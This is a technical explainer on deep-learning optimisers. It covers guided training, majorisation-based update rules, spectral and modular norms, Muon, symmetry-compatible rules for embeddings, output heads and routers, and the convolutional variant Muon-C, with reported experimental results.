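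The guided networks also became more likely to get the same examples wrong as their guides. Subramaniam and colleagues trained one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 as its guide and another with a vision transformer. The errors of the two trained networks overlapped about as much as those of the two guides.

The guided networks have the same architecture, and so the same hypothesis class, as the unguided ones. Better weights were therefore available, but ordinary training failed to find them. The evidence does not show how much of the gap between architectures comes from the training path. Even with guidance, the deep fully connected network reached only 13.1%, compared with 89.2% for a trained ResNet-18. Subramaniam and colleagues also didn't train the networks to convergence, and they count a network as trainable once its original problem, such as immediate overfitting, disappears.

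In another experiment, the deep fully connected network had a guide for only the first 150 steps. It still avoided overfitting for the rest of training, which suggests that its usual random starting weights were much of the problem. The abstract of the 2025 conference version of *Training the Untrainable* also reports that initialising a network through guidance is enough to reduce overfitting.

This is compatible with the lower bounds for fully connected networks, which hold only if training treats all rotations, or at least all orderings, of the inputs alike. A convolutional guide breaks this symmetry because its responses depend on which pixels are neighbours, so the bounds no longer apply once guidance begins, even though the target is still fully connected.

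## How can an update rule be derived from an architecture?

The convergence proofs above show which networks gradient descent can train. One can also start with a network and look for an update rule that suits it. The choice of rule depends on how much a change in the weights changes the function the network computes, and the architecture determines this.

### Equal changes to the weights, unequal changes to the function

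A network that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, computes f(x) = x both when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and when w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 2, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. From the first starting point, one step of gradient descent raises both weights to 1.1, and the output rises from 1 to 1.21. From the second, one step gives w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 10.01, and the output rises from 1 to 11.01.

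The second step overshoots because the output is 100 times more sensitive to w₁ than to w₂, so gradient descent moves w₁ 100 times as far.

This flaw comes from how gradient descent measures a step. If g is the gradient, a small step Δw changes the loss by about g·Δw. This estimate fails for large steps, so an update rule needs a penalty on the size of the step. Gradient descent minimises

g·Δw + (λ/2)·‖Δw‖²

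where ‖Δw‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The minimum is at Δw = −g/λ, so the learning rate is 1/λ. The penalty treats all weights alike, whatever their effect on the function.

Researchers have tried other penalties for decades. Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient (1998) replaces the squared length with a quantity that approximates the squared change in the network's outputs. This requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹² entries for a million weights. K-FAC makes the method practical by approximating the matrix one layer at a time with products of much smaller matrices. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) reports that a 2019 version of K-FAC trained the language model BERT 18% faster than Adam. Path-SGD (2015) measures weights by their products along paths through the network, so it treats the two starting points above as the same.

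Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) object to both approaches in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*. The natural gradient uses a quadratic penalty, but a deep network's response to large weight changes grows much faster than quadratically. Path-SGD belongs to a family of methods that allow any measure of distance, so the chosen one is not guaranteed to fit the problem.

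### From a bound to an update rule

Bernstein's thesis derives the penalty from the network itself, using a general method called majorise-minimise. A majorisation is an upper bound on the loss that equals the loss at the current weights. The bound's minimum is therefore no higher than the current loss, and since the loss never exceeds the bound, moving to that minimum cannot raise the loss. For a neural network, the derivation has three steps.

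1. Bound the loss in terms of changes in the network's outputs.
2. Bound the changes in the outputs in terms of changes in the weights. This is where the architecture comes in.
3. Choose the weight change that minimises the combined bound.

For squared error, the first step compares the loss after an update with the straight-line prediction, loss + g·Δw. The loss exceeds this prediction by at most

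(current error) × (non-linear part of the output change) + ½ × (output change)²

where each quantity is a root-mean-square over the training examples.

The second step requires a way to measure the size of a matrix. A matrix turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. For example, diag(3, 0.1), the matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has singular values 3 and 0.1. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, so Wx is at most ‖W‖ times as long as x.

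The Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean length of a matrix's entries, is less informative about the matrix's effect than the spectral norm. The 100 × 100 identity matrix and a matrix whose only non-zero entry is 10 both have Frobenius norm 10, but their spectral norms are 1 and 10. As a weight change, the first would change a layer's output by a vector as long as the input, while the second could change it by a vector ten times as long as the input.

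Bernstein works out the second step for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and just multiply the input by L matrices in turn. The loss is still not convex, because the weights multiply each other. The spectral norms of the matrices set a limit on how large the output can be. As a share of this limit, the change in the output is at most

(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1

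If each layer changes by 1%, the bound is about 10% for 10 layers and 170% for 100 layers. The change per layer must therefore shrink as the network gets deeper. With 100 layers that each change by 0.1%, the bound is again about 10%. In general, if every layer changes by a fraction η/L, the bound stays below e^η − 1 at any depth.

Minimising the combined bound is difficult because there are so many ways to divide a change among the layers. Bernstein simplifies the problem by assuming that every layer moves along its own negative gradient by the same fraction η/L. If G_l is the gradient for layer l, the rule is

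W_l ← W_l − (η/L) · ‖W_l‖ · G_l/‖G_l‖

Only η remains to be chosen, and the bound is lowest at η = ½·ln(1 + r), where r is proportional to the size of the gradients. When r is tiny, the step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. When r is large, making the gradients 100 times larger adds only about 2.3 to η. Bernstein suggests that this may explain why the steps of popular optimisers such as Adam barely depend on the scale of the gradient.

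He tested the rule on ReLU networks of various widths and depths, trained on CIFAR-10. The training loss at a given η was much the same for all of them. Without the factor 1/L, the best η fell as the networks got deeper. He kept η constant during each run, so the results support the scaling with depth but do not test the logarithmic formula.

### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Bernstein's rule fixes the direction of each layer's step in advance. The same kind of bound can also determine the direction. For small steps, the bound above is proportional to the square of the largest relative change in any layer, so it has the same form as the penalty in gradient descent, with a different norm. The general problem is to minimise

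g·Δw + (λ/2)·‖Δw‖²

where ‖·‖ can be any norm. To solve it, write the step as −c·t, where t has norm one and c is the step's size. The expression becomes −c·(g·t) + λc²/2. Whatever c is, the best t is the one that makes g·t as large as possible. If this largest value is D, the best size is c = D/λ, and the bound guarantees that the loss falls by at least D²/(2λ). This method is called steepest descent in the chosen norm.

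With the Euclidean norm, t points along g, which gives gradient descent. With the spectral norm, the solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's gradient as

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The σᵢ are the singular values, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. For a step direction T, the quantity to maximise is σ₁·(u₁ᵀTv₁) + σ₂·(u₂ᵀTv₂) + …. If T has spectral norm one, no bracket can exceed 1. The matrix u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … maximises the sum because it makes every bracket equal to 1. This matrix is the polar factor of G, which has the same singular vectors as G but with all non-zero singular values equal to one. D is the sum of G's singular values.

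If the gradient is diag(3, 0.1), for example, gradient descent moves 30 times as far in the first direction as in the second. The spectral rule moves equally far in both, because the gradient's polar factor is the identity matrix.

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that, without their running averages, several existing optimisers are steepest descent in different norms.

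| Norm of the step | Direction of the step | Optimiser without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | the gradient | gradient descent |
| Largest entry | the sign of each entry | Adam |
| Spectral | the polar factor | Shampoo |

Shampoo (2018) multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse fourth roots of accumulated matrices. Without the accumulation, the result is exactly the gradient's polar factor, although Shampoo was originally motivated quite differently. Using the spectral norm for neural networks goes back to Carlson and colleagues in 2015.

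For a single linear layer with squared error, the spectral bound needs no approximation. If each input has length √d_in, Bernstein and Newhouse prove that

loss after the step ≤ loss + G·ΔW + ½ · (d_in/d_out) · ‖ΔW‖²

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and G·ΔW is the sum of the products of matching entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the bound also holds with the Frobenius norm in its place, but it is looser. With diag(3, 0.1), this hardly matters. The guaranteed decrease is proportional to 3.1² = 9.61 for the spectral norm and 3² + 0.1² = 9.01 for the Frobenius norm. But if a gradient has one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1, the two numbers are 166 and 10. The spectral rule's advantage therefore comes from the combined effect of many weak directions. When the gradient comes from a small batch, some of these directions may be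 mostly noise, and the rule amplifies them too.

Adam and the spectral rule both equalise the two directions of the gradient diag(3, 0.1), but they differ on gradients that aren't diagonal. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). All its entries are positive, so the sign rule changes every weight by the same amount, and this update maps the input (1, −1) to zero. The polar factor is again the identity, so it affects both directions equally.

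Rotating a layer's inputs rotates its gradient and the gradient's polar factor in the same way. Li and colleagues' rotation argument, which does not cover Adam, therefore applies to a fully connected network trained entirely with the spectral rule. Such a network would still need a lot of data on the tasks in their theorems, even if it trained quickly.

### Combining the layers

A network needs one norm for all its weights. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds this norm from the norms of the network's parts, following the way the parts are combined. It describes each part, or module, by its function, a norm for its weights and two numbers.

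- The sensitivity limits how much a change in the module's input can change its output.
- The mass is the module's share of the learning, and the user chooses it.

A module is "well-normed" if a small weight change of norm ε changes its output by at most ε, and the sensitivity is a valid limit. Suppose module 1 feeds into module 2. Their masses m₁ and m₂ add up to m, their sensitivities multiply, and the norm of the combined weight change is the larger of

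(sensitivity of module 2) × (m/m₁) × (norm of module 1's change)

and

(m/m₂) × (norm of module 2's change)

For example, suppose modules 1 and 2 have masses 1 and 3, and module 2 has a sensitivity of 2. If the combined change has norm one, module 1's change can have norm at most 1/8 and module 2's at most 3/4. Module 2 can double the effect of module 1's change, so the two changes contribute at most 1/4 and 3/4 to the change in the final output, in proportion to the modules' masses. A similar rule covers modules that work side by side. Applying the two rules repeatedly gives a norm for any network made of well-normed parts, and the network is then well-normed too.

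Large and colleagues also prove that, for the whole network, the loss differs from its straight-line prediction by at most a constant times the squared modular norm of the step. Another set of recursive rules gives this constant from the properties of the individual modules. For a residual network whose blocks each contribute a fraction 1/L of their output, the constant does not grow with the depth L. The 1/L factor resembles the 1/H scaling of residual connections in the convergence proof by Du, Lee and colleagues.

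In their experiments, Large and colleagues used the norm only to rescale the steps of Adam or SGD, layer by layer. This limits the size of each layer's step but leaves its direction unchanged, so gradient descent would still move 30 times as far in one direction of diag(3, 0.1) as in the other. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) goes further and derives steepest descent in the modular norm. The solution for a linear layer is

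√(d_out/d_in) × (polar factor of the gradient)

and the masses and sensitivities then set the size of each layer's step, as in the example. The layers get different norms according to their role, and embeddings and convolutions have rules of their own.

Because the modular norm is a maximum over the layers, every layer can use its full allowance at once. An earlier method by Flynn (2017) added up the layers' norms instead. With a sum, the best step puts the whole allowance into the layer where it reduces the loss most, so each step updates only one layer.

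Bernstein and Newhouse describe this as a type check. A gradient maps weight changes to changes in the loss, so it is a different kind of object from a weight change, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only after a "duality map" converts the gradient into a step. The choice of norm determines this map.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

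The factor √(d_out/d_in) is needed because each output of a wide layer adds up many small changes. Suppose a layer's input has 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and the sign rule takes one step on a single example, changing every weight by the learning rate α. On that same input, the 1,000 changes to an output's weights all push it in the same direction, shifting it by 1,000α. With 4,000 entries the shift is 4,000α, so the learning rate must be four times smaller to have the same effect.

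The modular norm avoids this because it measures a vector by the root-mean-square (RMS) of its entries, which does not grow with width. An input with an RMS of 1 has length √d_in, and an output with an RMS of 1 has length √d_out. A weight matrix that maps one to the other must therefore stretch the input by a factor of √(d_out/d_in). *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) shows that a network keeps learning features at any width if the spectral norms of both its weights and its updates scale as √(d_out/d_in).

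Their condition also gives an elementary derivation of maximal update parametrisation, or µP. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced this set of scaling rules in 2021, using an analysis of infinitely wide networks. With µP, developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one, which takes less compute than tuning the wide network directly.

The same reasoning explains how features can change a lot while the weights barely move. A square layer of width 10,000 with random Gaussian weights of variance 1/10,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 100. The gradient from a single example has only one non-zero singular value, so a step along it with spectral norm 1 also has Frobenius norm 1, or 1% of the layer's. Yet this step changes the layer's output for that example by a vector about as long as the output itself.

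Small movements in the Frobenius norm are therefore not enough to put a network in the kernel regime. This also explains a fault that Bernstein's thesis identifies in Bernstein and colleagues' 2020 rule. The rule limited the relative change in the Frobenius norm, and it does not scale properly with width.

Large and colleagues tested whether learning rates transfer between networks of different sizes. They trained small GPT language models on web text and residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying width and depth. When they rescaled steps in the modular norm, the best learning rate for a small network was close to the best for larger ones, for both Adam and SGD. At a fixed learning rate, performance held up better as networks grew with the rescaled optimisers than with the ordinary ones. Some of the benefit may come from changes to the architecture, because learning rates for ordinary Adam also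 transferred better on their version of GPT than on a standard one.

The masses still need tuning. Large and colleagues found the best total mass for the hidden layers by experiment, although the value that worked on a small network also worked on a larger one.

### Muon

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. For each weight matrix W in the hidden layers, it repeats three operations.

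1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of past ones, called the momentum: M ← μM + G, where μ is slightly below one.
2. Compute an approximate polar factor O of M.
3. Update the weights: W ← W − αO.

The second operation uses a Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, this divides M by its Frobenius norm to get X and then repeats

X ← (3/2)·X − (1/2)·X·Xᵀ·X

The directions in the decomposition of X stay the same, and each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³. If s is between 0 and √3, it converges to 1 as this step is repeated. For diag(3, 0.1), the scaled singular values are about 0.999 and 0.033. The larger stays near 1, while the smaller reaches 0.25 after five rounds and 0.98 after ten.

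Muon uses a polynomial with an extra term and tuned coefficients, 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. It raises small singular values much faster but never converges to exactly 1. After Muon's usual five rounds, the singular values in the example are about 0.70 and 1.13. Their ratio has changed from 30:1 to about 1:1.6, so the originally weaker direction now gets the larger step.

Bernstein and Newhouse report that Jordan got the Newton–Schulz method from their earlier paper and used it to set a speed record for training a small language model.

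### How loose the bounds are

A majorisation can be correct but too loose to use. Bernstein's bound compares the change in the output with the largest output that the spectral norms allow, and actual outputs can be far smaller. A wide square matrix of random Gaussian weights, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, has a spectral norm of about 2. With ten such layers, the largest output allowed is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the typical one, and because it appears squared in the denominator of r, the formula would give extremely small steps. Starting with orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all one, avoids the problem at the beginning of training.

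Activation functions make the bound much looser. The 2020 theorem by Bernstein and colleagues covers some non-linear networks, though not ordinary ReLU networks, and it multiplies the bound by an additional factor for each layer. With a "leaky" ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, this factor is at least 10, so ten layers make the bound at least ten billion times larger. Bernstein and colleagues drop these factors to obtain a usable rule, and they present the result as a modelling assumption rather than a theorem.

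An experiment supported the predicted effect of depth. Bernstein and colleagues trained networks with 2 and 16 layers on MNIST, then moved their weights along the gradient by increasing amounts. In the deep network, the loss and the relative change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the move, while in the shallow one they grew far more slowly. The product form of the bound describes how sensitivity grows with depth, even though its constants are useless.

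*Automatic Gradient Descent* (2023) is a more demanding test because it also uses the bound to set the step size, leaving no learning rate to tune. The method trained a 32-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 that Adam and SGD failed to train at their default learning rates. On a ResNet-18, it did about as well as the best-tuned versions of both. It also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to a test accuracy of 65.5%. These networks had no regularisation or bias terms, so that figure isn't comparable with those from standard training recipes. Still, the experiments show that a rule derived this way can train real networks without tuning.

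Large and colleagues are more cautious about relying on full majorisations. They cite a study by Cho and Shin in which a method using second-order information converged significantly faster than one based on majorisation. Most later methods, including Muon, take the update direction from the bound and let the user choose the step size.

### Who chooses the norm?

The mathematics of steepest descent works with any norm. For a smooth loss, every norm gives a valid bound if λ is large enough, so validity alone is not a reason to choose the spectral norm. Bernstein and Newhouse call choosing a norm and its λ an "art". A good norm gives a tight bound and an update that takes little compute. How tight the bound is depends on the network and the data.

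The case for the spectral norm is stronger within a single linear layer, where it follows from the squared error, than across layers. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining the layers' norms, such as taking the maximum or the square root of the sum of squares. The choice changes the relative sizes of the layers' steps but not their directions.

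Steepest descent multiplies each step by D, which shrinks as the gradients shrink. Muon leaves D out, so its steps stay the same size until the user lowers the learning rate. Crawshaw and colleagues built an optimiser, MuonMax, that restores D and combines the layers in a new way. MuonMax was much less sensitive to the learning rate than Muon.

The best results came from adding Momo, which adjusts the step size using the fact that the loss can't fall below a known minimum, usually zero. On language models with up to 774 million weights, this combination matched or outperformed Muon and worked well over a range of learning rates several orders of magnitude wider. Following the theory more closely helped in this case, although Momo is a separate idea that improved every optimiser tested.

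### How far Muon departs from the derivation

Muon in practice differs from steepest descent in several ways besides its approximate polar factor and fixed step size. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, point out that the derivation does not account for momentum. Muon takes the polar factor of a sum of gradients from different steps, so its update isn't in the steepest direction at the current weights.

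The derivation does not cover weight decay either, although the most successful versions of Muon use it. Chen and colleagues show that weight decay of strength λ makes Muon keep the spectral norm of each weight matrix below 1/λ. This brings the weights closer to meeting an assumption of the modular norm, since a linear layer is well-normed only while its weights stay within a certain spectral norm. Large and colleagues ensured this only at the start of training. But the limit from weight decay can be much too loose. With λ = 0.1 it is 10, whereas a well-normed square layer needs a norm of at most 1.

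Muon updates only the hidden weight matrices, and Adam usually trains the remaining weights. Crawshaw and colleagues prove that the combination is still steepest descent in a single norm for the whole network. However, the part of this norm that covers Adam's weights depends on Adam's running averages and changes at every step. That part is built to reproduce Adam's updates, so it describes what Adam does but gives no independent reason to use Adam.

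The scale factor varies too. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, offers three versions of it for a matrix with A rows and B columns. The table gives each version's multiplier for the polar factor, before the learning rate is applied.

| Version | Factor | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's | √(A/B) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Jordan's original (default) | √(A/B), but at least 1 | 2 | 1 |
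| Moonshot's | 0.2·√max(A, B) | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Only the first is the factor from the modular norm. The AI company Moonshot chose its version so that developers could reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW. The entries of a polar factor have an RMS of 1/√max(A, B), so multiplying by 0.2·√max(A, B) gives every matrix an update with an RMS of 0.2, which matches AdamW's updates according to PyTorch's documentation. But if a matrix becomes four times larger in both dimensions, Moonshot's factor doubles, while the modular norm's factor stays the same. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a learning rate tuned on a narrow network to transfer to a wide one with Moonshot's version.

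As of October 2025, Crawshaw and colleagues knew of no evaluation of steepest descent in the full modular norm. According to Nagwekar, the framework is also hard to use because it lacks a theory of running averages and becomes intractable for complex architectures. Muon's results therefore support using polar factors within layers, but they provide little evidence about the rules for combining layers.

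## Can the update rule be matched to each type of layer?

When a network is trained with Muon, some layers are usually trained with Adam instead. Existing theory does not fully explain why, as *MuonIO* (2026) points out for the first and last layers of language models. One way to choose a rule for each layer is to identify which changes to the layer's description leave what it represents unchanged.

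### The symmetry principle

A weight matrix describes a linear map in particular coordinates. If the coordinates rotate, the same map has different entries. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, argue that an update rule should not depend on arbitrary choices of this kind. Let D be the gradient or momentum, U the update rule and g a change of description. They require

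U(g·D) = g·U(D)

Changing the description and then computing the update must give the same result as computing the update and then changing the description. This is equivariance, applied to the update rule instead of the network.

For an ordinary matrix, g rotates the outputs by P and the inputs by Q, which turns D into PDQᵀ. For example, rotating both sets of coordinates by 45° turns diag(3, 1) into the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The sign rule that underlies Adam gives the identity matrix for the first matrix and a matrix of ones for the second. The second update should also be the identity, because rotating both sets of coordinates together leaves the identity unchanged. Adam's running averages don't fix this, because Adam still squares and divides each entry separately.

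The polar factor is the identity matrix in both cases. In general, polar(PDQᵀ) = P·polar(D)·Qᵀ, because rotations change the singular vectors of D but not its singular values. Momentum is a weighted sum of gradients, so it rotates the same way, and Muon therefore keeps the symmetry.

Lau and Su also prove a converse, that every continuous rule with this symmetry keeps the singular vectors of D and can change only its singular values. Both taking the polar factor and plain gradient descent, which leaves the singular values as they are, satisfy this condition. The principle therefore counts against Adam but gives no reason to prefer Muon to gradient descent. That preference needs a separate argument, such as one based on steepest descent in the spectral norm.

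Rotation is also not an exact symmetry of most hidden layers. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the hidden units changes the function the network computes. Lau and Su require only that rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way, not that the loss stays the same. The layers discussed next have more restricted symmetries, which permit more kinds of update.

### Embeddings, output heads, SwiGLU and routers

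A language model's embedding matrix has one row per token (a word or part of a word) and one column per hidden feature. Reordering the tokens makes no difference, but a mixture of two tokens is not a token. The rows can therefore be reordered but not rotated, while the columns can still rotate. Neither change affects the length of a token's row, so the update rule can use these lengths. Lau and Su consider three kinds of rule:

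- A row-norm rule divides each row by its length. Rows (3, 4) and (0, 0.1) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so both tokens get steps of the same length.
- A spectral rule uses the polar factor, which equalises directions in the space of features.
- A hybrid rule does both, one after the other.

Adam treats all the rows alike, so it passes the reordering test, but it fails when the features rotate.

The output head also has one row per token. It turns the last hidden vector into a score for each token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every row of the head adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lau and Su remove this redundant part of each update by subtracting the update's average row from each of its rows.

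Shifting every token's logit by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, but rescaling the gradient's entries can create one. Suppose the gradients for one feature and three tokens are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to zero. The sign rule turns them into −1, 1 and 1, whose average is 1/3. With 100,000 tokens, a single training example pushes the correct token's logit one way and all the others the opposite way, so the sign rule's step is almost entirely a shared shift.

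This redundant movement shows up in training. In one model, with row-norm updates for the embeddings and AdamW for the head, the logits reached a root-mean-square size of 20.2, which fell to 2.6 after subtracting their average. When the head used centred row-norm updates instead, the size was 4.5 both before and after subtracting the average. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't affect predictions, but developers try to limit logit growth because it can make training unstable. Centring doesn't prevent every kind of growth, though, as the hybrid rule had the smallest logits on average but the largest extreme values.

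SwiGLU is a common form of the multilayer perceptron inside a language model. It computes

W_down · (σ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

where σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The hidden units can be reordered if all three matrices change together, but they can't be rotated, because σ and ⊙ work entry by entry. The gate and up matrices have one row per hidden unit, so they can use the same three rules as embeddings. The down matrix has one column per hidden unit and uses the same rules on its columns.

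A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with several alternatives, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The router matrix has one row per expert. Reordering the experts or adding the same constant to all their scores changes nothing, so Lau and Su use centred row-norm, spectral or hybrid updates for this matrix.

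Reordering is a special case of rotation, so the polar factor is allowed in all these layers. The principle allows a wider choice of rules for them, including Muon.

### How much the new rules help language models

Lau and Su trained four language models based on published designs, on 3.9 to 7.4 billion tokens of web text. Their baseline used Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the embeddings, the output head and any routers. The table compares this baseline with runs that replaced AdamW with row-norm updates. The loss is the average of −ln(probability of the correct next token) on held-out text.

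| Model | Weights | Training tokens per weight | Loss with AdamW | Loss with row-norm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 style | 0.63 billion | 11.0 | 2.800 | 2.794 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 style | 1.09 billion | 6.8 | 2.776 | 2.743 | 0.033 |
| OLMoE style (experts) | 2.82 billion | 1.7 | 2.700 | 2.665 | 0.035 |
| Smaller gpt-oss (experts) | 3.47 billion | 1.1 | 2.924 | 2.862 | 0.062 |

A reduction of 0.062 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 6% higher. The gains grow with model size, but the larger models were also trained on fewer tokens per weight, so a rule that mainly speeds up early training could produce the same pattern. Lau and Su warn against treating the comparison as a scaling law, since the models also differ in design and vocabulary.

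The evidence is strongest for the Gemma-style model, the only one for which Lau and Su report repeated seeds and a learning-rate sweep. Average loss over three seeds was 2.717 with hybrid updates for the embeddings, head and SwiGLU matrices, compared with 2.759 with AdamW for the embeddings and head. The loss varied by only a few thousandths between seeds. In a sweep of four learning rates per rule, the worst result for row-norm or hybrid updates was better than AdamW's best.

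Most of the gain came from the output head. Row-norm updates for the head alone lowered the loss by 0.029, compared with 0.031 for the head and embeddings together. Hybrid updates for the embeddings alone raised the loss by 0.057, although the learning rates in these mixed runs were not retuned.

The gain from changing the router's update rule is less certain. Developers usually add penalties to the loss that keep the router from overusing a few experts, but Lau and Su left these out of their main experiments. In the gpt-oss model without penalties, switching only the router from AdamW to row-norm updates lowered the loss by 0.023 and cut the share of unused experts from 24% to 2%. With the penalties, no experts went unused under either rule and the switch lowered the loss by only 0.009, so the penalties already provide much of the same benefit.

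None of these experiments isolates symmetry as the cause. Row-norm updates differ from AdamW in other ways, such as giving all the weights in a row the same scaling. The one direct test of centring compared polar updates for the router, and the loss was 2.8670 with centring and 2.8666 without. Such a small difference was to be expected, since the gradient has no redundant part and the polar factor doesn't create one.

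Hybrid updates for the SwiGLU matrices gave a lower loss than Muon in five of six comparisons on the two models without experts. Both rules respect the symmetry of the hidden units, so symmetry can't explain the difference. Lau and Su suggest that row normalisation helps when a matrix has many more rows than columns and the gradients of its hidden units differ greatly in size.

### A version of Muon for convolutions

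A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters stores nine channel matrices, one for each position in the filter. Each matrix has one row per output channel and one column per input channel. Ordinary Muon places the nine matrices side by side and takes the polar factor of this wide matrix. The wide matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch, but patches overlap, so the effect on a whole image can be larger. For example, a one-channel filter of nine ones has spectral norm 3 as a map from a patch to a number, but it multiplies every pixel of a uniform image by 9.

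*Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) instead uses the convolutional layer's effect on the whole image. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Because convolution treats all positions alike, it keeps each wave's frequency and only mixes the channels. The layer therefore acts as a separate matrix on the channels at each frequency, and its spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices.

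Qing and Li get a new rule by transforming Muon's momentum to frequencies and taking a separate polar factor for each frequency. Taking a single polar factor of the whole transformed momentum and transforming back would give the ordinary Muon update, because the transform acts like a rotation and the polar factor rotates with its input.

A one-channel filter with two positions shows the difference. Suppose its momentum is (1, 2).

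1. Ordinary Muon scales the whole vector to length one, which gives (1, 2)/√5.
2. Muon-C first computes the two frequency components, (1 + 2)/√2 and (1 − 2)/√2.
3. It takes the polar factor of each component separately. For single numbers this is the sign, so the result is (1, −1).
4. Transforming back gives (0, √2), which points in a different direction from (1, 2).

For a 3×3 filter, Muon-C uses nine frequencies, one for each of the filter's nine channel matrices, so every update transforms back to a 3×3 filter. An update that used all the frequencies of the image would transform back to a larger filter. Qing and Li found that, in a trained network, typically about a quarter of such an update's squared size fell outside the 3×3 area.

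The ideal step would decrease the linear approximation of the loss as much as possible while keeping the layer's spectral norm within a limit at every frequency. Muon-C guarantees this limit only at its nine sampled frequencies, so the norm can be higher in between. Along one axis, the matrix halfway between two sampled frequencies is a weighted sum of the matrices at all three, with weights of size 2/3 for the two nearest and 1/3 for the other. Its norm can therefore be up to 5/3 times the limit. With both axes, the factor is 25/9.

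Dividing the step by 25/9 brings it within the limit everywhere. Before the division, the step achieves a decrease at least as large as the ideal step's, because it is subject to fewer limits. After the division, it achieves at least 9/25, or 36%, of the ideal decrease. For ordinary Muon, the corresponding factor is 3 and the guaranteed fraction is 1/3. The improvement is small and concerns the worst case for a single step with exact polar factors, so it doesn't guarantee faster training.

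### Image quality with and without tuning

Qing and Li trained an image generator with 36 million weights on CIFAR-10, using flow matching, a method related to diffusion. Muon-C or ordinary Muon updated the 3×3 filters, which hold 84% of the weights, and AdamW updated the rest. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better results. In the first two rows of the table, the updates to the filters were about the same size under all the rules. In the other rows, each optimiser used the best of ten learning rates, chosen by its final score.

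| Training | Muon-C | Ordinary Muon | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 steps, matched updates | 9.87 | 22.26 | 51.31 |
| 400,000 steps, matched updates | 3.47 | 3.83 | 3.81 |
| 40,000 steps, tuned | 10.37 | 24.97 | 51.37 |
| 200,000 steps, tuned | 3.85 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 400,000 steps, tuned | 3.42 | 3.54 | 3.83 |

Over three repeats at a common learning rate, Muon-C's final lead over ordinary Muon averaged 0.25. About half of that lead arose because the learning rate was too low for ordinary Muon, which did best at four times that rate. Tuning reduced the final lead to 0.12. Muon-C's large early lead remained after tuning, but by 200,000 steps the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On this task, Muon-C therefore helps mainly by producing good images sooner, and its final images are only slightly better.

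In the matched runs, Muon-C reached ordinary Muon's final score with 38% less computation in the network. The saving is probably smaller against tuned Muon, which reaches a better score. Each Muon-C step also takes 15.5% longer than a step of ordinary Muon.

On ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, the tuned scores were 12.02 for Muon-C, 13.24 for ordinary Muon and 13.53 for AdamW (lower is better). But ordinary Muon had scored 13.04 at the common learning rate, which was one of the ten in the sweep, so the fairer comparison is 12.02 against 13.04, which still favours Muon-C. In image classification with three other networks, Muon-C's final accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher than ordinary Muon's.

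A different method gave less encouraging results. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*, Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the singular values of the whole convolution close to one while keeping the filter at its original size. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained for 30 epochs (passes over the data) reached 74.5% accuracy with their method, 74.8% with ordinary Muon and 70.3% with SGD. In one-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of iterations from 10 to 100 made the singular values more nearly equal but lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 85.1%.

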